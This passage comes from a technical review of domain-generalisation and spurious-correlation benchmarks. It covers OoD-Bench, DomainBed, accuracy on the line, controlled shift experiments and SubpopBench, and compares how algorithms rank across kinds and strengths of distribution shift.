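| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 | 0.86 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 | |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 | |
| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 | |
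| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | |

Camelyon17 contains images of tissue from five hospitals. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles in different surroundings. In the version used here, vehicles are mostly on snow or beaches in the training data and in forests or on grass in the test data. In the CelebA version, 94% of the women in the training data are blond, compared with about 24% in standard CelebA.

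The method badly underestimates the correlation shift in NICO, presumably because snow and forests are harder for a network to isolate than red and green coloring. NICO has the largest correlation shift of the three datasets according to the group shares, but the smallest according to the estimates.

The estimates seem to identify which kind of shift dominates in PACS. Ye and colleagues repeated them with four networks, five data splits and each style held out in turn, and none of the 80 estimates of correlation shift exceeded 0.02. The estimates of diversity shift varied much more. With the ResNet-18 used for the main result, they ranged from 0.56 to 0.97. With the other three networks, 15 of 60 were above 1, which is impossible under the definition, and one was 2.68. The Camelyon17 estimate has the same problem, and its error bar is so wide that the estimate gives little information about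 the size of the shift.

Two of the ImageNet results are harder to accept. The estimated diversity shift for ImageNet-R was only 0.06, although its drawings and paintings should differ from ImageNet's photographs much as the PACS styles differ from one another. The estimated correlation shift for ImageNet-V2 is nearly as high as that of Colored MNIST, although ImageNet-V2 is a new collection that looks almost the same as ImageNet. The ImageNet-V2 result may be due to chance, because the method fits a density to each class and ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class.

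*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) scored how unfamiliar the images of one domain were to a model of another, and found the domains in standard benchmarks poorly separated. This does not necessarily contradict the figure for PACS, because a network trained to separate two domains needs only one consistent difference, such as the white background of a sketch. A general measure of unfamiliarity may give that difference little weight.

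Ye and colleagues did not estimate the shifts in VLCS or the chest X-ray collections, and Camelyon17 is a poor substitute for a measurement on X-rays. They do mention VLCS, along with PACS, as a dataset whose division into domains produces diversity shift. The way LabelMe and VOC2007 label street scenes suggests that VLCS has some correlation shift too. Drains appear in both the training and test images of CXR14, so testing only on untreated patients changes how common drains are among the positive cases.

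### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

The comparison used DomainBed's code and search procedure. Ye and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-18 because they expected algorithms to differ more on a smaller network. For Colored MNIST, they used a two-layer network.

OoD-Bench scores each algorithm against ERM on each dataset. An algorithm gets +1 if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is inside. The scores are then added up separately over the four datasets with mostly diversity shift (PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and the three with mostly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO). The table gives both totals for ERM and eight of the other algorithms, with some of the accuracies.

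| Algorithm | PACS | Diversity total | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| RSC | 82.8% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6% | +1 | 30.5% | 85.8% | 69.8% | −2 |
| CORAL | 81.6% | 0 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
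| VREx | 81.8% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |
| DANN | 81.1% | −2 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |

No algorithm had a positive total on both kinds of shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet had positive totals on diversity shift and negative ones on correlation shift, while the reverse was true of VREx and GroupDRO. IRM was twice as accurate as ERM on Colored MNIST but 1.8 points less accurate on CelebA.

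Such a pattern has plausible explanations. RSC makes a network use more than its strongest features, which should help when some of those features are missing from a new domain. DANN makes features similar across domains, but the colours in Colored MNIST already have similar frequencies in every domain, so DANN puts little pressure on the network to remove them. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for the weak results of such methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, although its models also train on some unlabelled test-domain images. According to the paper, methods that match overall feature distributions often align the background, gender or colour instead of the feature that determines the label.

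Galstyan and colleagues also found different failures on the two kinds of dataset. On Colored MNIST, most domain generalisation algorithms learned features that were invariant across the training domains but not in the test domain. On Camelyon17, making the features invariant reduced their quality in unseen domains.

### How much the kind of shift explains

The totals ignore the size of each gain or loss. MMD has a diversity total of +2 because it beat ERM on three datasets (by 0.2 points on PACS, 0.5 on OfficeHome and 0.2 on Camelyon17) and lost on one (by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita). Because of that loss, its average over the four datasets was lower than ERM's. SagNet's average was also lower. Of the three methods, only RSC had a higher average than ERM, by about half a point.

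On PACS, OfficeHome and Camelyon17, 35 of the 45 gaps between ERM and another algorithm are under one point. ERM's error bar on PACS rounds to 0.0, so leads of 0.1 points for SagNet and CORAL count as wins. The error bars come from only three repetitions, and the score uses only ERM's.

The correlation totals have a different weakness, because an algorithm can earn a point while doing worse than guessing. VREx and GroupDRO got their +1 entirely from Colored MNIST, since both stayed within ERM's error bar on CelebA and NICO. GroupDRO's accuracy on Colored MNIST was 32.5%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. Seven algorithms earned a point on that dataset, but only IRM, VREx and MMD scored above 50%. MMD's 50.7% is so close to guessing that it may have learned very little about digits.

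The model selection rule also varied with the kind of shift. Ye and colleagues used training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, and the oracle rule for Colored MNIST and CelebA. For Camelyon17 and NICO, they validated on a separate domain that differed from both the training and test data. They argue that training-domain validation is unsuitable under correlation shift because it favours models that rely on the shortcut. Their argument is reasonable, but DomainBed's results suggest that VREx and IRM would have lost their advantage on Colored MNIST without test-domain labels. VREx's reversal from −1 to +1 may therefore depend as much on the selection rule as on the shift.

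Results on two datasets with the same kind of shift mostly don't agree, which suggests that the kind of shift doesn't largely determine which algorithms work. Across the 16 algorithms, the correlation between accuracy on Colored MNIST and on CelebA is about −0.1. Between PACS and Camelyon17, it is about −0.3 after leaving out MLDG, which did badly everywhere. No algorithm scored above ERM's error bar on more than one of the three correlation-shift datasets. Ye and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results have a consistent pattern within each kind of shift.

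The correlation between the two totals is also about −0.1, so success on one kind of shift gave almost no information about success or failure on the other. The experiment gives better support for the claim that a gain under diversity shift need not extend to correlation shift than for using the two numbers to pick an algorithm.

One further test did come out as Ye and colleagues expected. They trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2, which their method classifies as correlation shift. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. The same four algorithms' totals on diversity shift were in the reverse order, except that ERM and CORAL tied. However, this comparison depends on the doubtful estimate for ImageNet-V2, and CORAL normally compares several training domains, while this test had only one.

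The amount of training data can matter too. In the version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM beat ERM by 3 points with 500 training images but by only 1 point with 2,000, under the same shift. The paper argues that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds suit methods that use group or domain statistics because the spurious signals in these datasets are simple and change strongly. The subtler, higher-dimensional shifts in DomainBed's datasets may not meet the conditions these methods need.

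### Accuracy on the line

Other researchers have questioned whether many of these datasets can test for spurious features at all. *Accuracy on the Line* compared a wide range of models on data like their training data (in-domain) and on shifted data (out-of-domain). On variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on satellite images and wildlife photographs, models with higher in-domain accuracy also tended to have higher out-of-domain accuracy. If spurious features were doing serious harm, at least some models should gain in-domain accuracy by using them and lose out-of-domain accuracy.

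Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects the datasets more than the models. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A dataset without such a shift is "misspecified" for detecting this reliance, because a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data.

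The idea is easy to see in Colored MNIST. The digit gives the right label for 75% of images in every domain, and colour gives it for 85% of the pooled training data. Suppose colour is right for a share $q$ of the test images. A model that follows colour on a random share $s$ of images, and the digit on the rest, has

$$\text{in-domain accuracy}=0.75+0.10\,s,\qquad \text{out-of-domain accuracy}=0.75+(q-0.75)\,s.$$

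If $q=0.8$, in-domain and test accuracy both rise as the model relies more on colour, because the correlation has weakened only slightly. Relying on colour lowers test accuracy only when $q$ is below 0.75. In the standard test domain, $q=0.1$, and each point of in-domain accuracy gained through colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points.

This condition is different from having a large correlation shift, because the formula in *OoD-Bench* measures how much a relation changes, not whether the change hurts a model that uses it. For example, test domains with $q=1$ and $q=0.7$ both have a correlation shift of 0.15, but a model that relies on colour is always right in the first and does worse than one that relies on the digit in the second.

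The results in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) fit this account. Standard algorithms did well on the two Colored MNIST domains where colour usually matches the label and badly on the one where it usually doesn't. Adding another domain where colour usually matches the label did not close the gap. Adding one where it usually doesn't brought the worst domain's accuracy much closer to the others', because the training data then contained evidence against the shortcut.

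A diversity shift can also lower the accuracy of a model that relies on a shortcut. If the test digits were all blue, a model that relied on red and green to classify them would do worse than one that used their shape. So PACS can in principle test reliance on texture when sketches are held out, even if the correlation shift is zero.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited datasets from DomainBed, the suite that includes PACS and VLCS, and from WILDS, a collection of shifts that arise in real use. Most of these datasets had accuracy on the line, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Stanford HAI's account of the research. This offers another reason for ERM's strong results in DomainBed. If a correlation also helps in the test domain, a method that gives it up can only lose accuracy.

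The pattern can vary within a single dataset. For sketches and photographs in PACS, models with almost the same in-domain accuracy can differ widely in out-of-domain accuracy. That alone does not show that spurious features cause the difference, because a network can also fail on an unfamiliar style if it never learned the right shapes.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations, similarly describes DomainBed's datasets other than Colored MNIST as tests of domain generalisation rather than of spurious correlations.

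Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events outside researchers' control, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation. Stanford HAI also reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line and to avoid averaging results across datasets. It gives the example of a pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains and so could do well on accepted benchmarks but still fail on new data.

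### When the pattern misleads

Accuracy on the line is an imperfect test of a dataset, because it also depends on how the models are trained. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) added wrong labels to the training data of Colored MNIST and a satellite-image dataset, and models with higher in-domain accuracy then had lower out-of-domain accuracy. On the satellite images, the usual positive relation remained when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels. The same dataset can therefore look well specified or misspecified depending on its labels and the length of training.

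Pooling different kinds of test image can also create a positive relation. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. One classifier detects the collapsed lung in 68 of those 80 patients and in 14 of the 20 without a drain, for a total of 82. Another relies more on drains and detects it in 76 patients with a drain and 10 without, for a total of 86. If drains are equally common at two hospitals, the second classifier may score higher overall at both, although it misses more patients without drains.

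Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such cases in widely used benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the test images on which models with higher in-domain accuracy tend to have lower out-of-domain accuracy. Some subsets contained more than half of the test set. A search for images that break a pattern will probably find a few by chance, so the size of these subsets and the recognisable features their images share are more persuasive evidence than the existence of the subsets alone.

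This finding weakens the advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. A dataset that has this pattern overall may still contain a subset that is a useful test of spurious features. In CXR14, for example, the overall pneumothorax score doesn't show the difference between treated and untreated patients. Scoring suitable subsets separately could be more informative than discarding the whole dataset, provided that researchers choose the subsets without looking at which method does best on them.

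### Other uses of the two-way division

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) draws a similar distinction between marginal and conditional spurious correlations. In its first example, everyone in the training images has black hair and everyone in the test images has grey hair, and the model becomes less confident. In the second, the link between gender and hair colour reverses in the test images, and so does the model's prediction. The first example resembles the blue digits above, and the second resembles the reversal of red and green.

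NICO++ has its own measures of covariate shift (a change in the images) and concept shift (a change in how images relate to labels). *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that earlier datasets fall in a narrow part of the possible range on these measures. This agrees with *OoD-Bench*, which found that most datasets have almost none of one kind of shift.

Ye and colleagues left open whether any algorithm can do well on both kinds of shift, and suggested using their estimates to choose an algorithm if none can. Choosing this way requires labeled images from the test domain before training begins, and those images could also be used to tune the model or retrain its last layer. *OOD-Chameleon* (2024) examines the broader question of whether the choice of algorithm can be learned.

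Most later work has focused on one of the two kinds of shift. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model can be almost perfect on its training distribution yet fail on another because of a spurious correlation. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to tables of data instead of images, but test only diversity shift. They removed connected regions from 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the removed regions. Their model, a sum of smooth curves, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees (P = 0.006). Smooth curves can plausibly bridge a gap in the data, but smoothness doesn't help a model identify which of two correlated columns will remain reliable.

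## Experiments with controlled single and combined shifts

The styles in PACS differ in many ways at once, so a gain on its sketches could have several causes. Controlled experiments change one known attribute at a time. Researchers take images already labelled for several attributes, such as shape and colour, and choose which images go into the training set. They can then create several kinds of shift from the same images and test every method on each shift.

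### Resampling by shape and colour

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) define three such shifts in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*. Their running example is dSprites, a dataset of squares, ellipses and hearts, which they coloured red, green or blue. The task is to name the shape. The table shows how many squares of each colour a training set might contain (the numbers are invented).

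| | Red squares | Green squares | Blue squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 298 | 1 | 1 |
| Low-data drift | 148 | 148 | 4 |
| Unseen data shift | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Test set | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A spurious correlation ties each colour to one shape, so in the first training set most ellipses would be green and most hearts blue. Low-data drift makes a colour rare for every shape, and an unseen data shift removes it from training.

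In *OoD-Bench*'s terms, the spurious correlation is a correlation shift and the unseen colour is a diversity shift. Low-data drift is neither if blue images have the same mix of shapes in training and testing, because both datasets contain blue and its relation to the label does not change.

For a label $y$ and another attribute $a$, the images follow

$$p(x,y,a)=p(y,a)\,p(x\mid y,a).$$

Resampling changes only $p(y,a)$, so a blue square looks the same in training and testing. This rules out a problem with VLCS and chest X-rays, where two sources can label the same kind of image differently.

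Other tools let researchers set the strength of a shift. *OOD-Chameleon* measures a spurious correlation by the share of training images in which label and attribute agree, and can combine this correlation with an uneven mix of labels or attributes. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) adds a coloured square to every training image as a shortcut. It creates a diversity shift by training on orchids, poppies and roses, then testing on sunflowers and tulips.

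### Nineteen methods and no consistent winner

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods. They used four datasets of simple objects, plus Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs.

The best method depended on the shift. Under a spurious correlation, augmentation with CycleGAN, an image generator, was consistently best. CycleGAN learns to change one attribute and keep the rest, for example turning a red square blue, so it can supply combinations that are scarce in training. Like GroupDRO, it needs attribute labels. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet was best. Under an unseen data shift, pretraining and the usual ImageNet augmentation, which crops images and changes their colours at random, were most reliable.

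These results also varied by dataset. Under an unseen data shift, pretraining was best on the simple objects, but augmentation or DANN did better on Camelyon17. Colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, perhaps because the colour of stained tissue helps identify a tumour.

The results also depended on the choice of label. When Wiles and colleagues had networks predict the colour of unfamiliar shapes instead of the shape of objects in unfamiliar colours, every method was almost perfect. A network can identify a colour without using the shape, so a new shape does little harm.

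Domain generalisation algorithms gave limited gains, and JTT did not consistently beat the baseline. Wiles and colleagues oversampled the rarer parts of the training data for the baseline, which made it stronger than plain ERM and gave it part of the benefit of a reweighting method.

### Twenty-six methods under seven shifts

Jeon and colleagues extended this design to combinations of shifts. They used three datasets of simple objects (dSprites, Shapes3D and SmallNORB), CelebA with gender as the label, and the clothing dataset DeepFashion. Each dataset has three attributes besides the label, which gave nine ways to create a single shift and 24 ways to create a combination, or 165 pairs of training and test sets across the five datasets. Camelyon17, iWildCam and the satellite image dataset fMoW bring the total to 168.

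The 26 methods include debiasing methods, general augmentations and image-text models. The experiments produced over 100,000 models. The table gives average accuracy for the main types of method, with networks trained from random weights ("scratch") or pretrained on ImageNet.

| Method | Controlled, scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
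| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Debiasing (UBNet, PnD, OccamNets) | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| GroupDRO and BPA | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain generalisation | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| IRM and CausIRL | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

"Controlled" refers to the five resampled datasets and "real-world" to the other three. BPA finds groups itself and reweights them. The single-domain methods include SagNet and three methods that generate altered training images.

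Jeon and colleagues conclude that a method which helps with one shift tends to help with others, and that general augmentation does best overall. They base the first conclusion on a chart of each method's gain over ResNet-18 under each shift, averaged across the five controlled datasets.

Augmentation helped most on those datasets when the network was not pretrained, gaining 7.4 points. With pretraining it gained 2.2 points, and one of the four augmentations scored below the plain network. Pretraining alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 19 points. All three debiasing methods scored below the plain network once pretrained, although all but UBNet had beaten it when trained from scratch.

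On the real-world datasets, augmentation reduced accuracy in models trained from scratch and appeared to add 6.7 points in pretrained models. That gain may be inflated. Jeon and colleagues say all algorithms used a ResNet-18 backbone, but on iWildCam each augmentation method used exactly as much memory as the plain ResNet-50 and over three times as much as ResNet-18. If those methods ran on a ResNet-50, they should be compared with the plain ResNet-50, and augmentation's lead is then only 0.5 points.

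The choice of baseline also affects how consistent the methods look. Jeon and colleagues give separate results for 16 methods. Seven of them outperformed a pretrained ResNet-18 on all three real-world datasets, but only two outperformed a pretrained ResNet-50 on all three (AutoAugment and ADA, which adds adversarial noise to images). Nine outperformed the ResNet-50 on one or two datasets, and five on none. L2D, which learns its own style changes, was 8.1 points better than the ResNet-50 on Camelyon17 but 2.7 points worse on iWildCam.

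### Combined shifts

In a combined shift, each attribute shifts in its own way. For example, colour may predict shape in training while purple backgrounds appear only in the test set. An X-ray classifier that relies on chest drains would face a similar combination at a new hospital with different scanners.

Jeon and colleagues compared the difficulty of the shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, because the other datasets could not provide training sets of equal size. Shapes3D, for instance, had 65 training images with a spurious correlation and 624 with low-data drift. Accuracy generally fell as the number of shifts rose. But a spurious correlation alone was harder than low-data drift and an unseen data shift together, and adding either of these to a spurious correlation made almost no difference.

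This may be because accuracy had little room left to fall. Only 1% of the training images broke the spurious correlation. A network that classified dSprites shapes by colour alone would get a third of the balanced test set right, and if its accuracy is already near that level, a second shift can't lower it much further. The order of difficulty also depends on how strong each shift was made. A spurious correlation that held for 60% of the training images, rather than 99%, would probably reduce accuracy less than a missing colour.

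### CLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4o

Image-text models can classify pictures from a written prompt, without training on the dataset. The table compares their accuracy with that of a pretrained ResNet-18 trained on each task.

| Model | Controlled average | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (large) | 86.2% | 13.7% | 23.5% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.2% | 4.6% | 16.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.6% | 51.8% | 25.6% | 58.1% |
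| ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 59.5% | 41.1% | 84.4% |

CLIP and LLaVA performed close to chance on Camelyon17, which has two classes. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The controlled scores are weak evidence of robustness. Jeon and colleagues created the shifts by changing the training set, but these models never used that set, so their accuracy was the same under every shift. That accuracy reflects how well the models' earlier training covered shapes, faces and clothes.

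LLaVA's accuracy also depended on the wording of the prompt, ranging from 49% to 86% on dSprites across three prompts. Jeon and colleagues report the best prompt for each dataset, so they effectively chose the prompt by test accuracy. Fine-tuning LLaVA on the real-world datasets raised its accuracy to 91.1% on iWildCam, 72.7% on fMoW and 95.3% on Camelyon17, so its earlier low scores came largely from a lack of training on these tasks.

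### Why fixed datasets give a different picture

The consistency that Jeon and colleagues report seems to conflict with *OoD-Bench*, where methods that beat ERM on one kind of shift often lost to it on the other. The mix of methods and the averaging could account for much of the difference. Suppose a method's gain on one shift in one dataset has two parts, a general gain $g$ that is the same everywhere and a specific gain $h$ that varies independently. If researchers average over $D$ datasets, the correlation between the methods' gains on two shifts is

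$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_h^2/D},$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_h$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. Let both be 4 points. The correlation is then 0.50 on single datasets and 0.83 with averages over five. If the methods are more alike, with $\sigma_g=1$, it is 0.24 with averages and only 0.06 on single datasets. The specific gains are equally large in all four cases.

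Jeon and colleagues' pool probably has a large $\sigma_g$, because it compares networks with and without extra augmentation. All four augmentations also improved accuracy when training and test data had the same distribution, so part of their benefit is unrelated to shifts. In DomainBed, by contrast, the baseline already includes augmentation and pretraining. Someone with a single new dataset needs to know about gains on single datasets, and the averages are least informative about those.

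The two comparisons also have few methods in common. RSC, MMD and VREx, which had opposite results on the two kinds of shift in *OoD-Bench*, are not among the 26. GroupDRO, IRM and SagNet appear in both, but with pretraining they scored −0.3, −1.3 and 0.0 points relative to ResNet-18 on the controlled datasets, so there was hardly any gain to transfer.

The settings may have hurt the performance of some methods. Jeon and colleagues searched over learning rates but fixed IRM's penalty at 100, far below the value in the original experiments. They also used training-domain validation, which puts debiasing methods at a disadvantage when there is a spurious correlation.

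These differences do not explain why the results conflict for small training sets. Wiles and colleagues found that general augmentations did poorly when they reduced the amount of data, yet the same four augmentations did best when Jeon and colleagues trained models from scratch on as few as 49 images. Jeon and colleagues repeated the experiments on Shapes3D and CelebA with up to three times as many images and found a similar overall trend.

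The findings may also not extend to PACS, VLCS or chest X-rays, since neither set of experiments includes them. In other experiments, augmentation helped on PACS and CXR14 but hurt on VLCS, so it can't be relied on across all three.

### The same shift at different strengths

A method's advantage can disappear even when the kind of shift stays the same. In *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added ten levels of random noise to MNIST digits. They trained models on clean digits and the lightest noise, using ERM and more than 20 domain generalisation algorithms. For each algorithm, the table shows results for the three models out of 20 that did best at level 4.

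| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% | 78.8% | 50.6% | 30.5% |
| SD | 81.7% | 57.7% | 35.7% | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

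CAD is meant to remove domain information from a network's features, and SD penalises large outputs. With the small network, CAD was 0.9 points ahead of Mixup at level 4 but 10.6 points behind at level 6. With ResNet-50, ERM and SD were almost equal at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. Testing only at level 4 would not have revealed either of the large gaps at level 6.

The results depended on the network as much as on the noise. At level 4, VREx was 12 points better than ERM with the small network but 33 points worse with ResNet-50. Method rankings from a single backbone, such as the ResNet-18 in Jeon and colleagues' controlled experiments, may therefore not hold for another.

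Heat maps show that the ERM model used small local details of each digit, while the CAD model used more of its overall shape. This may explain why models fail suddenly, since local details work well until the noise covers them.

Robustness to a strong shift does not guarantee robustness to a mild one. Li and colleagues trained networks on clean images plus one strongly shifted set. Training on strong noise also protected the networks against milder noise, but training on the largest rotation of digits could lower accuracy at small angles. When photographs were altered to look as if taken in the dark, training on the darkest level reduced accuracy even on the clean images.

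Pretrained features can be fragile as well. Li and colleagues trained a new last layer on CLIP's features using clean digits. On other clean digits, it matched a network trained from scratch, but at the lightest noise level, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind. Rotation did much less harm, and at large angles CLIP was clearly better. Li and colleagues suspect that this kind of noise is rare in CLIP's training data. Wiles and colleagues retrained the whole pretrained network instead of only its last layer, which may also help explain why they found gains.

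## SubpopBench: why benchmarks rank methods differently

In controlled experiments, the best method changed with the dataset, the network and the strength of the shift. Rankings also differ between benchmarks that use the same training rules and the same score, worst-group accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from SubpopBench, the testing framework Yang and colleagues built for their 2023 comparison of 20 algorithms.

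### Four kinds of subgroup shift

SubpopBench has 12 datasets: six of ordinary images, three of chest X-rays and three of text. For each algorithm and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in all.

They describe an image $x$ by its core features $x_{\text{core}}$, such as the shape of a bird, and its attributes $a$, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

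$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The first factor is the evidence from the bird itself, which should stay the same everywhere. The other two can change, which leads to four kinds of shift: spurious correlations, class imbalance, attribute imbalance and attribute generalisation. In class imbalance, some class is rare in training. Attribute imbalance corresponds to what Wiles and colleagues call low-data drift, and attribute generalisation to what they call unseen data shift. In attribute generalisation, the attribute may be missing for only some of the classes.

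The table shows worst-group accuracy on six of the datasets when the methods had no attribute labels, even for validation. Methods that normally balance groups instead balanced classes.

| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM | Best method | Methods above ERM, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, both imbalances | 69.1% | DFR, 89.0% | 16 |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | Resampling, 74.1% | 12 |
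| CheXpert | Both imbalances | 41.7% | DFR, 75.8% | 12 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | Focal loss, 68.7% | 1 |
| NICO++ | Both imbalances, attribute generalisation | 35.0% | DFR, 38.0% | 2 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 27.7% | ReWeightCRT, 33.1% | 8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance and make no progress on attribute generalisation. Living17, which tests on unfamiliar kinds of animal, is a partial exception. ReWeightCRT, which retrains the last layer with more weight on rare classes, gained 5.4 points there.

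A further experiment suggests why the gains are uneven. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 points under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under attribute generalisation. As with DFR, retraining the final layer cannot add features that the network never learned.

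These methods can fail even on spurious correlations if the correlation is strong enough. In CXRMultisite, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital collection and 90% of the healthy patients from another. ERM had an average accuracy of 98.3% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. With group labels, DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 22.2% and GroupDRO 19.3%, and both scores varied widely between runs.

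Lacking group labels for validation did surprisingly little harm when Yang and colleagues chose models by accuracy on the worst class. They lost an average of 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy compared with choosing on the test groups themselves. Choosing by average accuracy lost 10.2 points.

### Waterbirds and NICO++

SubpopBench's version of NICO++ has 60 classes of objects, plants and animals and six attributes: autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water. Each combination of class and attribute supplies up to 25 validation images and 50 test images. Combinations with fewer than 75 images supply none for training, so the model has to recognise some classes in surroundings where it has never seen them.

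Bell and colleagues reanalysed SubpopBench's published results for methods with full access to group labels. DFR scored highest on Waterbirds (91.0%) but second lowest on NICO++ (23.7%, compared with 37.6% for ERM). The methods' scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ depends on DFR. It is about −0.15 across the 19 methods in the published tables and about +0.18 without DFR. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero with so few methods, so the results show that Waterbirds is a poor guide to NICO++, but not that success on one predicts failure on the other. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is also sensitive to a single method, rising from about 0.4 to 0.7 without MMD, which scored only 24.4% on CelebA.

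DFR's failure on NICO++ probably comes more from scarce data than from spurious features. NICO++ has up to 360 groups, some of them tiny, so a validation set balanced across groups may contain too few images to fit a new last layer for 60 classes. Without attribute labels, DFR only had to balance the classes, and in that setting it was the best method on both datasets.

The NICO++ score is also very noisy. In the runs without attribute labels, class reweighting scored exactly 25.0% in all three repetitions. A group of 50 images can't produce that score, so the worst group must have been smaller, and a single image could change the score by several percentage points.

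Bell and colleagues then ran the methods themselves and chose settings on the validation set, whereas the published results they had reanalysed used settings chosen on the test set. LISA, which trains on blends of images from the same or different groups, did best on Waterbirds with 87.0%. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, did best on NICO++ with 37.8%, followed by resampling with 35.6%. Both NICO++ figures match the average of three runs that each scored either 33.3% or 40%, so focal loss may lead because of a single run.

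### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three tests of whether a benchmark can measure how well methods deal with spurious correlations:

- ERM's accuracy should differ between groups, since otherwise there is no failure to correct.
- Different methods should have different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

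ImageNetBG, which replaces the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, fails all three tests. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across its groups is only 0.65 points. MultiNLI, a language dataset, passes the first two tests but fails the third because its agreement with other benchmarks is unrelated to how similar they are.

To measure similarity, Bell and colleagues train two copies of the same network, one with ERM and one with group reweighting. They compare how much probability the two models assign to the correct labels of the worst test group:

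$$K=\log\frac{P\big(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{reweighted}}\big)}{P\big(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}}\big)}$$

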